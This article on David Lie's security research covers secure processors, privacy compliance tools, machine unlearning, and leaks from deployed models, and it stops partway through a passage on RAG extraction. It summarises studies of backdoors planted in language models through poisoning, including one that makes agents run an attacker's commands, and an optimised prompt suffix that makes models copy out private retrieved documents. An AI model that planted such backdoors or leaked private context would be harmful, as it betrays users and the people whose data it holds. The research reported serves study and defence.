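# David Lie's research on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and his direction of the Schwartz Reisman Institute

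## David Lie's path from secure processors to machine learning

David Lie is a computer security researcher and a professor at the University of Toronto, with appointments in electrical and computer engineering, computer science and law. Since July 2024 he has also directed the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI). Lie describes his goal as making computer systems "more secure and trustworthy". Most of his work concerns processors, operating systems, and tools that search software for faults. He published his first paper on the security of a machine learning model in 2021, two decades after his first paper on processors.

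Lie earned his first degree at Toronto in 1998 and his doctorate at Stanford in 2004, according to *David Lie*, a staff profile from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law. He was chief security architect at Enomaly, a Toronto-area startup, in 2009 and 2010, and a visiting research scientist at Google in 2016 and 2017. He now holds a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship. Before he became SRI's director, he joined its research leadership team when the institute was new, as he announced in *David Lie appointed to the Schwartz Reisman Research Leadership Team*.

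### A hospital, its model and its attackers

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patient records to predict who will need intensive care, then offers the model online to other clinics. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the records. During inference, the trained model takes a new patient's details and returns a prediction. Before asking whether the system is secure, a researcher writes down a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. The hospital needs several threat models because different people can reach different parts of the system.

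A clinic that contributes records can attack a model before it is trained by adding false records or altering real ones. This attack, called data poisoning, can make the trained model misbehave, for example by rating every patient on a certain drug as low risk. Even without an attack, a patient who asks for her record to be removed poses a problem, because training has by then spread its influence through the whole model. Lie took up the removal problem in 2021 with Nicolas Papernot, a machine learning security researcher at Toronto, and six others.

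Once the model is online, anyone who can query it may try to work out from its answers whose records were used to train it. Without reading the answers, some attackers can use a side channel, which is a leak through a by-product of computation, such as its timing. For example, an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic may still learn something from how long each reply takes.

If the hospital rents its computer from a cloud company, the company's staff or another customer on the same hardware may also try to read or corrupt the model in memory. One defence is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's operating system. Patients and regulators have only the hospital's word for all this, so they may want an audit, in which someone other than the builder checks that the system has the properties the builder claims.

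### XOM, a processor that treats the operating system as an attacker

Lie's research began with secure processors meant to protect software vendors, whose likely attackers were their own customers. *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software* (Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, 2000) opens with an industry estimate that piracy cost software companies $11 billion in 1998. It proposes a processor called XOM, for "eXecute Only Memory", that could run a program without letting anyone read it. The design became Lie's Stanford dissertation under Mark Horowitz, *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper-Resistant Software* (2003).

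The threat model is severe. The attacker may hold the machine in their hands, control its operating system and tap the wires to its memory. Only the processor chip is trustworthy. Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz (2003), in *Implementing an Untrusted Operating System on Trusted Hardware*, describe how protection works from there:

1. Each processor holds a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone may know the matching public key.
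2. The vendor encrypts the program with a random key, then encrypts that key with the public key of the buyer's processor. Only that chip can recover it, so a pirated copy will not run elsewhere.
3. A special instruction makes the processor recover the program's key and start decrypting the program's instructions.
4. Inside the chip, data stays unencrypted for speed. The hardware tags each value with its owner and blocks every other program from reading it.
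5. When a value leaves for main memory, the processor encrypts it and adds a keyed hash, a check code computed from the value and its address. If an attacker forges a value, or moves a genuine one to another address, the code no longer matches and the processor rejects the value.

The operating system still has to interrupt programs, save their data and restore it later. On an ordinary computer, it can read everything as it does this. Lie and his co-authors needed an operating system because sharing a machine among many programs is too complex to build into hardware. They therefore let it move a protected program's data without being able to read it. To pause the program, the operating system uses an instruction that encrypts and hashes each of the program's registers (the processor's working slots), then stores the results. The processor picks a new key at every interruption, which stops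 the operating system from restoring an old copy. A hostile operating system can still prevent the program from running.

In *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software*, Lie, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) tested this reasoning with a model checker, a tool that checks every state a simplified model of a system can reach. They compared an ideal machine, on which a program runs undisturbed, with one under a hostile operating system, and counted any state where the two differed as tampering. They found that a malicious operating system could extract only limited information and that its one major attack was denial of service.

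Nobody had built a XOM chip, so the performance figures come from a simulator. The team added about 1,900 lines to IRIX, a commercial operating system, and ran a music player and an encryption library on it. Neither slowed down by more than about 2%. Full protection would have slowed them more. The design made each application responsible for guarding against memory replay, in which an attacker puts back an old but genuine value, and the two test programs had no such guard. A proposal for preventing replay in hardware carried a performance penalty of about 25%.

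Encryption also could not stop a hostile operating system from recording which pages of memory a program touched, and in what order. The system could do this by marking every page as absent and logging each resulting fault. If the hospital's software used different pages for different diagnoses, that record would be a side channel. Lie and colleagues pointed out this leak themselves.

The Vector Institute, a Toronto AI institute where Lie is a faculty affiliate, calls XOM a precursor of the commercial technologies SGX and TDX from Intel and SEV from AMD in its profile *David Lie*. This description fits XOM's idea better than its engineering. Like XOM, SGX treats the operating system as hostile and encrypts protected data on its way to memory, but it has no ownership tags in its caches and relies on checks when the processor translates memory addresses. SGX also guards against replay and can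 prove to a remote party which code it is running, whereas XOM relied on a secret hidden inside the program. Other research groups developed several of these features in the years between XOM and SGX. The page-level leak remained in SGX, and Lie's group has since published attacks on trusted execution products.

### From phone apps to consent forms

Lie's turn to privacy and law began when he and Lisa Austin, a law professor at the University of Toronto, asked whether Android apps obey their own privacy policies. They built a prototype called AppTrans with funding from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The Office's *Towards Dynamic Transparency* (2018) presents it as a tool to reveal data practices that users, developers and regulators could not see.

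The full report is Austin, Lie and colleagues' *Towards Dynamic Transparency* (2018). In *OPC project report on Android Application Transparency posted*, Lie wrote that over half the apps did not adhere to their stated policy. In 80% of those cases, the cause was poor transparency about what third-party libraries collect. These libraries are ready-made components, often for advertising or analytics, that developers add to their apps. A developer can therefore publish a false policy unintentionally, and a law that holds companies to their published promises addresses only part of the problem. In *Automating Accountability?*, Lie, Austin and colleagues (2021) wrote about this "third party problem" for a law journal.

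Lie became a founding member of the IT3 Lab, which works on transparency through technology and policy, and then joined the law faculty. He wrote at the time that his research was "turning more towards issues in privacy, technology and policy". His group later studied how more than 1,700 smartphone users dealt with app permissions, and it built a classifier for the text of privacy policies.

The latest step is Cosmic, a tool that looks for breaches of the consent rules in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ying Li of the University of California, Los Angeles, is the first author, and Lie and Austin are among the co-authors. *Breaking the Illusion* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a leading security conference in 2026, examines ordinary web forms that ask for a name and an email address, rather than the much-studied cookie banner. One example,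 from a magazine publisher, tells readers to tick a box if they do not want emails. Readers who leave the box unticked are signed up, although the GDPR does not count silence as consent.

Cosmic first reads a site's privacy policy to find the purposes for which the site relies on consent, since the GDPR allows other legal grounds too. A software agent driven by a language model then clicks through the site, for at most 30 steps, looking for the forms that match those purposes. Cosmic translates each form into a uniform description, and a language model extracts facts from its wording, such as who is collecting the data and why. The final stage uses no language model. It checks the facts against nine consent requirements, which the team wrote with a legal expert's advice as rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. For example, a consent box that is already ticked is a violation. The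 same facts always give the same verdict, so errors can arise only when the policy and forms are read.

The nine rules yield seven types of violation. Two of the researchers labelled 150 forms by hand to test Cosmic, which then ran on 5,823 English-language websites and found about 3,600 consent forms.

| Violation | Real cases among the 150 test forms | Share of forms flagged in the large run |
|---|---|---|
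| No information on withdrawing consent | 99 | 89.6% |
| Box ticked in advance | 13 | 1.4% |
| Several purposes under one consent | 7 | 12.1% |
| Data collector not named | 3 | 12.2% |
| Purpose not stated | 1 | 7.9% |
| Opt-out in place of opt-in | 1 | 0.6% |
| No genuine choice | 1 | not given |

Li and colleagues report that Cosmic caught 98.6% of real violations in the test and cleared 99.1% of compliant cases, and that 94.1% of the forms in the large run broke at least one rule. The test results call for some caution because, for three of the seven violation types, a perfect detection rate rests on a single example. Withdrawal information was also missing from 66% of the test forms but from almost 90% of the rest, a gap far too wide for chance if the 150 test forms were a random sample, as Li and colleagues describe them. Either the test forms were unusual or the tool flags violations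 more readily outside the test. The paper also gives two different totals for violations, 3,384 and 3,485. In both the test and the large run, however, missing withdrawal information accounts for most of the violations.

Cosmic also examines only the consent form. If the hospital asked patients for consent online, the tool could detect a pre-ticked box, but not whether the hospital later trained its model on the records of people who refused. Detecting a problem also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. The researchers notified 30 website operators and received one reply.

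### How much of the work concerns machine learning

Cosmic uses machine learning to check something other than a machine learning model. Lie's publications also include work on protecting machine learning models from attackers, which is easy to confuse with work like Cosmic because the titles of both include security and AI.

ANVIL is a clear example of machine learning used for security. It searches program code for vulnerabilities, and the hospital might run it on the software behind its website. The usual approach trains a detector on code that experts have labelled as safe or vulnerable, but such labels are scarce. Wang, Liu and colleagues, including Lie (2024), started from the observation that most code is not vulnerable, so a language model trained on huge amounts of it should assign vulnerable lines a low probability. ANVIL hides one line at a time, has the model fill the gap from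 the surrounding code, and compares the result with the original. The line's score combines its improbability under the model, whether the two versions match exactly, the model's confidence, and the line's complexity.

On one benchmark, with the best fixed amount of surrounding code, a vulnerable line outscored a harmless one 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This signal is weak, but on a second benchmark ANVIL's accuracy in its top three picks was 1.8 to 2 times that of three detectors trained on labelled code. The team also used ANVIL to steer fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. ANVIL still needed some labelled code to calibrate its score. The case for an indirect method also rested on models of the GPT-4 generation, which did little better than chance when asked directly whether code was vulnerable,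 and their results are weak evidence of how the models of 2026 would perform.

Most of Lie's publications are on systems security, including memory safety, Android, cloud computing and protected hardware. His own list has 85 items from 2000 to 2026, and five of them deal with the security or privacy of machine learning. At least five others, including ANVIL and Cosmic, use machine learning as a tool. *David Lie*, a bibliography page that covers the years to 2025, adds three preprints on fooling audio models, timing leaks from language models, and extracting data from systems that let a model look up documents. These bring the total on machine learning security and privacy to eight out of 88. When he was named director in 2024, the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* described his current research as covering mobile platforms,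 cloud security and the divide between technology and policy.

Lie has also done much of his machine learning work with specialists. Papernot co-wrote three of the five papers on the list. Gururaj Saileshwar, a hardware security researcher at Toronto, co-wrote two more, from 2025 and 2026, on attacks against the kind of hardware that runs models.

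## Removing training data from a model, and what that does against poisoning

When a patient asks a hospital to erase her record, a clerk can delete it from the database in seconds, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training takes many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so her record influenced every step that came after it. Nobody has an efficient way to measure or subtract that influence in a large neural network. Comparing the model with a second one trained without her record doesn't isolate the influence either, because the starting values and the order of records are random, and even two runs on identical data give different models.

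The dependable way to remove a record from a model is to retrain from scratch without it, which takes a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed organising training so that less of it has to be repeated. They called the method SISA, for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated, and presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. Lie and Papernot's six co-authors were all students.

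Under their strict standard, unlearning succeeds only if training with a record and then removing it produces exactly the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as training without the record. The standard compares probabilities because training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce different models. Differential privacy, which caps how much any one record can influence a model, does not meet this standard. Its cap is always above zero, since a cap of zero would stop the model from learning anything.

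### How SISA training works

1. **Shards.** The hospital splits its records into separate parts, or shards, so that each record sits in only one.
2. **Isolation.** It trains one model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can influence only the model for its own shard.
3. **Slices.** It divides each shard further into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. Before adding each slice, the hospital saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's internal numbers at that moment.
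4. **Aggregation.** For a new patient, every model makes a prediction and the majority wins.

Suppose the deleted record was in slice 30 of shard 7. The hospital loads the checkpoint saved just before slice 30, removes the record and retrains that shard's model from there, leaving the other models unchanged. Sharding works with any kind of model, but slicing needs one that can continue learning from where it stopped. A neural network can do this, whereas a decision tree has to start again when new data arrives.

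### What a deletion costs

Bourtoule and colleagues measured how much retraining a deletion requires by counting the records that go through training again, after checking that training time rises in proportion to that count. If 60,000 records are split into 20 shards, each shard holds 3,000, so deleting one record means retraining on about 3,000 records instead of 60,000.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. For N records, S shards and K requests that arrive at random and get handled one at a time, the expected total is

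(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S).

The main term, KN/S, corresponds to retraining one shard per request, and the rest accounts for shards shrinking as records are removed. In the example, twenty requests require retraining on about 59,970 records, roughly as many as one full retraining.

The hospital can do better by saving up requests, since each affected shard then needs retraining only once. A given shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/S, and escapes all K with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of affected shards is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K), and the expected cost is

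N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

Twenty requests affect about 13 of the 20 shards, so the hospital retrains on about 38,500 records, or 64% of its data. Sixty requests affect about 19 shards. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA saves time only when there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards.

They argue that real requests are rare, about one per million records, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. But the limit is on the number of requests, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would receive 1,000 requests, enough to affect all 20 shards if the company processed the requests together.

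Slicing adds a smaller speed-up. For one request in a shard of D records, with R slices and e′ passes through the data, the expected number of records processed in retraining, counting repeats, falls from e′D to e′D(2/3 + 1/(3R)). The average speed-up therefore cannot exceed 1.5 times, however many slices there are. The paper's best case, a speed-up of (R + 1)/2, or 25.5 times for 50 slices, applies only when the record is in the last slice. When requests are handled in a batch, retraining restarts from the earliest affected slice, so the gain disappears once requests far outnumber slices.

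### Speed and accuracy in the tests

The main tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each, with deletion requests for about 0.003% of each dataset. Purchase contains shopping records, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and Mini-ImageNet is a smaller version with 100.

| Dataset | Records | Average records per class in each shard | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
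|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 6,250 | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN | 604,833 | about 3,000 | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 64 | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 64 | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The speed-ups depend mostly on the number of requests. For 4, 8, 18 and 39 requests, the batch formula alone predicts speed-ups of 5.4, 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 times, and slicing accounts for roughly the rest. Accuracy fell because each ImageNet model was trained on only about 64 examples of each category, too few to learn a thousand categories well.

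The ImageNet loss is measured in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. A single model trained on all the data scores 92.87%. Averaging the models' confidence in each label, instead of counting their votes, cut the average loss from 16.14 points to 11.77.

Transfer learning helped more. Bourtoule and colleagues used SISA only to adapt a model already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 categories. With 10 shards, the accuracy loss fell to about 4 points when only the model's top guess counted, and to under 1 point when any of its top five guesses could be correct. The hospital could start from a public model and apply SISA only to its patient records, as long as nobody asks it to delete the public data.

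### Splitting and voting against a poisoner

*Machine Unlearning* does not address poisoning. It argues that a defender against poisoning needs only to undo the harm to accuracy, whereas its own method is guaranteed to remove every trace of a record. No paper in Lie's bibliography to 2025 is mainly about data poisoning, but a grant-funded project at SRI now aims to check training data for tampering.

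However, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that a design much like SISA does limit a poisoner. Suppose 20 models vote on whether a patient is at high risk, and the result is 14 to 6. Each false record lands in one shard and can affect only the model trained there. Three false records can therefore change at most three votes, making the result at worst 11 to 9. A fourth could produce a 10 to 10 tie, and the outcome would then depend on a fixed tie-breaking rule.

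A lead of m votes survives up to m/2 added or removed records if ties go to the leader, or (m − 1)/2 if they go to the runner-up, rounded down in both cases. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one record and adding another. The 14 to 6 vote is therefore sure to survive one altered record, but not sure to survive two.

The proof requires two conditions that ordinary SISA training does not guarantee. First, a record's shard must depend only on that record. If the hospital assigned its records to shards in rotation, inserting one false record near the top would move every later record into a different shard and might change all 20 models. Levine and Feizi avoid this by computing the shard from the record's own contents. Second, training must be deterministic, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model. They ensure this by sorting the records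 and fixing the random choices in advance.

On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, an ensemble of 1,200 models was 95.85% accurate, and at least half of its test predictions provably withstood 448 added or removed images. With 3,000 models, that guarantee rose to 509 images, but accuracy fell to 93.36%. The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. An ensemble of 50 models was 70.16% accurate, and at least half of its predictions provably withstood nine added or removed images, under 0.02% of the training set. Using 250 models lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, because each model was too weak for a clear majority to form.

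*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned records any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean records needed for accurate predictions. If the conjecture is true, splitting the training set and having the resulting models vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model needs as few records as possible to predict accurately.

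### Why approximate unlearning leaves poison behind

The hospital may also discover the false records after training. SISA then removes them exactly by retraining the affected models without them. Approximate unlearning tries to save that computation by adjusting the finished model, for example by training it a little longer on the remaining data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. The conditions were generous, since each method received the full list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the original training computation. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, and others caused errors on chosen inputs or on any text containing a trigger word. No method removed every type of poison.

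A method's success against one attack did little to predict its success against others. When 1,250 poisoned images cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.62%, further training on clean data raised it to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% from retraining. The same method typically failed against attacks on chosen inputs, even though overall accuracy looked good.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a harmless poison to test the methods. They added random noise to some training examples, kept a copy of the noise, and later measured whether the model's behaviour still correlated with it. If a model has forgotten those examples, its behaviour should correlate with the old noise no more than with fresh noise. Most of the methods did well on the usual check, which uses a model's errors to infer whether it trained on a given record, but none fully passed the noise test.

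They suggest two reasons, and experiments on simpler models support both. Poison moves a model further than ordinary records do, and in directions that clean data barely affects, so more training on clean data does not undo the change. The models were small by 2026 standards, and newer methods may do better. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even when all the training data was clean, slightly altered test inputs can still distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one.

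Exact deletion is also limited, because the hospital must know which records to delete. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any unidentified poison will restore the trigger when the model is retrained. This applies to both SISA and full retraining.

### How much poison a language model needs

The voting guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records, and a small number can be enough to poison a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish only after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text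 as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They poisoned only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and kept the later stages clean. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for one trigger and 10.5% for another. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness, though a real agent would also encounter the trigger many times. Smaller models were less vulnerable. Some attacks still worked when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 100 billion. That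 is similar to the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the success of poison added during fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned documents. Diluting poisoned data with clean data can also help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on number sequences from another model that had instructions to answer in German. The new model kept answering in English when trained on these sequences alone. After its trainers mixed in clean sequences, it answered in German whenever a prompt contained a particular name.

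In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the general damage from poisoning, meaning how much worse poisoned models predict clean text. The loss on that text rose by approximately Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. They proved that smooth models of learning generally give an exponent of exactly 2, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers.

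Splitting the training data is a much better defence if a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents than if it depends on their share of the data. If the number matters, and 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 20 shards, each shard gets about 12, far below the 100 that failed in tests by Souly and colleagues. Splitting might then stop the attack, even though 250 documents are many more than the voting proof covers. However, an attacker who could predict the shards might put 250 documents into each of 11 of them and control the majority with 2,750. If the share matters, splitting does not weaken the poison, since each shard has about the same share as the whole dataset. These estimates rest on arithmetic alone and would need to be confirmed by experiment.

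### Objections to SISA

The retraining formulas assume random deletion requests, but people may choose them strategically. Twenty people who knew the shard assignments could each target a different shard, forcing the hospital to retrain all 20 models instead of the expected 13. Keeping the assignments secret makes this harder, and even in the worst case, a batch requires no more work than full retraining. Approximate methods face a similar attack. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can contribute records designed to be slow to delete.

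Strategic deletion requests can also undermine the guarantee. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) considered people who decide what to delete after seeing the model's predictions. Those predictions carry information about how the data was split, so the deletions may depend on the split. The models that remain then no longer match what training without the deleted records would have produced. Gupta, Jung and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on SISA and proposed using differential privacy to hide the random choices made in training.

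A harder problem is scaling SISA to a large language model. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, following a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If the same text were divided into 20 shards, each would have 13 billion tokens, enough by that rule for a model of only 650 million parameters. The owner would also have to run all 20 models to answer each question. Using SISA only for fine-tuning would avoid much of this, but it could not then remove pretraining data. Some recent work with SISA still uses small image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to remove whole categories from models trained on CIFAR-10, and leaves language-model architectures for future work.

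Splitting the data may reduce accuracy most on rare cases. If the hospital has 60 patients with an unusual disease, each of 20 shards gets about three, and most of the models may never learn to recognise it. The hospital could spread rare cases evenly or begin with a pretrained model, though neither adds examples of the disease. Bourtoule and colleagues suggested grouping people who are likely to request deletion into a few small shards, which saves retraining but might make the problem worse. They acknowledged that people whom a model treats unfairly may be the most likely to request deletion, and that grouping them could make predictions less fair. In a simulation with three countries, grouping lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%, but overall accuracy does not show whether predictions became less fair.

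Deletion can expose the person who asked for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, compared a model's answers before and after a deletion to work out whose record had been removed. On one decision-tree model, this attack scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect, while an ordinary attack scored near 0.5, little better than guessing. Publishing only the predicted label, without the model's confidence, prevented the attack. Withholding the confidence would also hide the vote counts, which Lie, Papernot and others later showed can leak private data from a similar ensemble.

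### Proving that a deletion happened

SISA's guarantee assumes that the hospital carries out the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues suggested that the hospital could publish its code and regulators could audit it. Inspecting the finished model would not be enough, because different training sets can lead to the same parameters.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues, including Papernot but not Lie, developed this point in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). They showed that even a log of every training step cannot prove that a record was absent, since other records can produce nearly the same steps. A dishonest hospital could therefore leave its model unchanged and present a plausible training history that omits the patient's record. They concluded that an auditor can check only whether the owner followed a particular procedure.

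Cryptography offers a way to check the procedure without trusting the owner. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) had the owner commit to a training set and prove that the model was trained on it. After a deletion, the owner proves that it updated the model correctly and that the new training set lacks the record. They implemented this for linear and logistic regression and for small neural networks. The proof covers only the data and model that the owner has committed to, so the hospital could still keep a copy of the record, or a second model trained on it, elsewhere.

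## How deployed models and their hardware leak private data

### Votes behind the noise

The separate models in SISA vote on each prediction. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot and others introduced in 2017, uses a similar vote to keep training records private. The hospital would train a "teacher" model on each part of its data. When a query arrives, PATE counts the teachers' votes for each possible answer, adds random noise to every count, and reveals only the answer with the highest noisy count.

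The noise provides differential privacy. To define its cap on any one record's influence precisely, take two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. PATE tracks the total ε its answers use and stops answering when it reaches a preset budget. One standard budget is 1.97, with δ at 0.00001. Under that budget, adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most about 7, apart from the small allowance δ.

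*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022), which Lie and Papernot co-wrote, describes how a client can use this noise to recover the teachers' votes. The client sends the same query many times and sees only the winning answers, but also knows how many teachers there are and how much noise PATE adds, which is public.

In one example, 250 teachers voted on a picture of a handwritten digit. Their votes for the digits 0 to 9 were [12, 7, 6, 30, 4, 161, 0, 10, 19, 1], so 161 teachers chose 5 and 30 chose 3. Without noise, PATE would answer 5 every time, and the client would learn nothing about the other votes. With noise, a digit wins whenever its votes plus its noise exceed every other digit's total, so digits with more votes win more often. The formula in the paper gives roughly these results for 10,000 identical queries:

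| Digit | Teachers' votes | Wins when the noise has a standard deviation of 40 votes | Wins at 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 9,700 | 5,100 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 770 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 | 450 |

The attacker searches for the vote counts that would best explain the observed wins. At the higher noise level, unpopular digits win often enough for the attacker to estimate their votes well. Although more noise normally strengthens differential privacy, it therefore made the attack more accurate in the tests. The trend must eventually reverse, because overwhelming noise would make every digit win a tenth of the time, but the tests stopped at 100 votes.

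Wang and colleagues tried to recover 30 sets of votes, half from MNIST and half from SVHN. Within standard privacy budgets, they miscounted an average of 11% of the votes for MNIST and 5% for SVHN. The budget was a poor safeguard, because attacks that used less of it were often more accurate.

The votes can reveal facts about a person that the query leaves out, because teachers tend to disagree more about people from groups that are rare in their training data. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained 250 teacher models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, after removing all information about education. They guessed that a person had a doctorate whenever fewer than 75% of the models agreed. On a test set in which half the people had doctorates, 75% of these guesses were right. In the full dataset, only about 1% of people had one, so the same rule would be right only about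 3% of the time, too rarely to identify individuals reliably.

The attack does not violate differential privacy, which guarantees only that the answers depend very little on any one training record. The person described in the query need not be in the training data. If the hospital offered PATE to other clinics, the guarantee would cover the patients whose records trained the teachers, but a clinic employee could still submit another patient's details and learn something about that patient that the details did not include.

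PATE could store its first answer to each query and repeat it, but an attacker could get around this by changing the query slightly. Storing answers is impossible in systems that keep queries secret from the operator. A strict limit on queries would block legitimate clients too, since they send about as many as the attacker. Wang and colleagues also suggest training models that work equally well for minority groups, which would make disagreement less revealing, but they note that no known method fully achieves this.

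### Reply times that reveal the reply

In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) considered an attacker who eavesdrops on the encrypted traffic between a user and a language model but cannot see the model's answers to that user. The attacker knows what task the service performs and can see the length of each message and how long each reply takes. They can also use the service as an ordinary customer beforehand to measure its behaviour.

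A language model generates its reply one token at a time at a roughly constant speed, so the response time gives a rough token count. That count can reveal the language of a translation, because the software that splits text into tokens produces more of them for some languages than for others. The same sentence also varies in bytes from one language to another. Zhang and colleagues profiled each language with 1,000 translations, then guessed a user's target language from 50 requests.

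Token counts can also reveal a classification. For example, the hospital's model might rate a patient's risk and then explain the rating. If its explanations of high ratings tend to be longer, a slow reply suggests high risk. The researchers tested this on tasks with two possible answers, where random guessing would be right half the time, compared with about one time in ten for translation.

| Task | Model | Correct guesses from exact token counts | Correct guesses from timing |
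|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English | Tower | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Translation from English | M2M100 | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| Translation from English | MBart50 | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Classification | Gemma 2 9B | 79.2% | 75.8% |
| Classification | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | not tested |
| Classification | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3% | not tested |
| Classification | GPT-4o | 86.9% | 74.7% |
| Classification | GPT-4o mini | 93.1% | not tested |

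The translation results varied widely around their averages. Timing identified Chinese and Russian every time on all three models, but only 34% of guesses were right for Portuguese on MBart50, because related languages are easy to confuse. The attack also depends on repeated requests. On Tower, precision fell from 82.5% with 50 requests to 48% with one.

The classification figures show a bad case rather than a typical one, because the researchers included worked examples in the prompts and gave longer explanations to whichever answer already tended to receive them. Gemma 2 leaked the class only 63% to 67% of the time when the examples were equally long for both answers, and the average was 55% when the other answer had the longer examples.

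On the researchers' own machines, the correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987. On GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, the correlation was 0.370, probably because of changing server loads and speed-up techniques. They partly corrected for this by sending their own requests at the same time to measure the service's current speed.

Asking for a 60-word explanation cut the attack's success on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but did not reduce it on Gemma 2. A more dependable defence is to pad every reply to the same length and delay the fast ones. For translation, this would increase response time by only about 13% for M2M100 and MBart50, but by an average of 93% for Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for its other languages. Changing how models split text into tokens would address the cause, but usually means retraining them from scratch.

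All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about services in 2026. The leak comes from generating text one token at a time, which Zhang and colleagues consider inherent in modern language models, although they expect newer speed-up techniques to make the leak less distinct.

### Private documents in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents it was not trained on. When a user asks a question, the system looks up relevant passages in a database and places them in the prompt before the question. The hospital could use RAG to answer staff questions from its case notes. This keeps the notes out of the model's parameters, but anyone who can make the model repeat its prompt can read them.

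Hu, Liu and colleagues, including Lie, studied this risk in *MARAGE* (2025). Their attacker is an ordinary user who cannot see the database or the full prompt and can only add text to their own question. The attack adds a string of about 20 tokens that an optimisation program has tuned to make the model copy out the retrieved passages. The program concentrates on the opening words of the copied text, since a model that has begun copying tends to continue. Without this emphasis, the attack's success rate in one test fell from 79.6% to 29.3%.

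The team tuned strings on 50 passages of web text, then tested them on unseen passages from four datasets. They used five open models with six to eight billion parameters. An attempt counted as a success only if the output contained the whole retrieved text, apart from differences in line breaks and special characters. For comparison, they tried a handwritten command to repeat the context.

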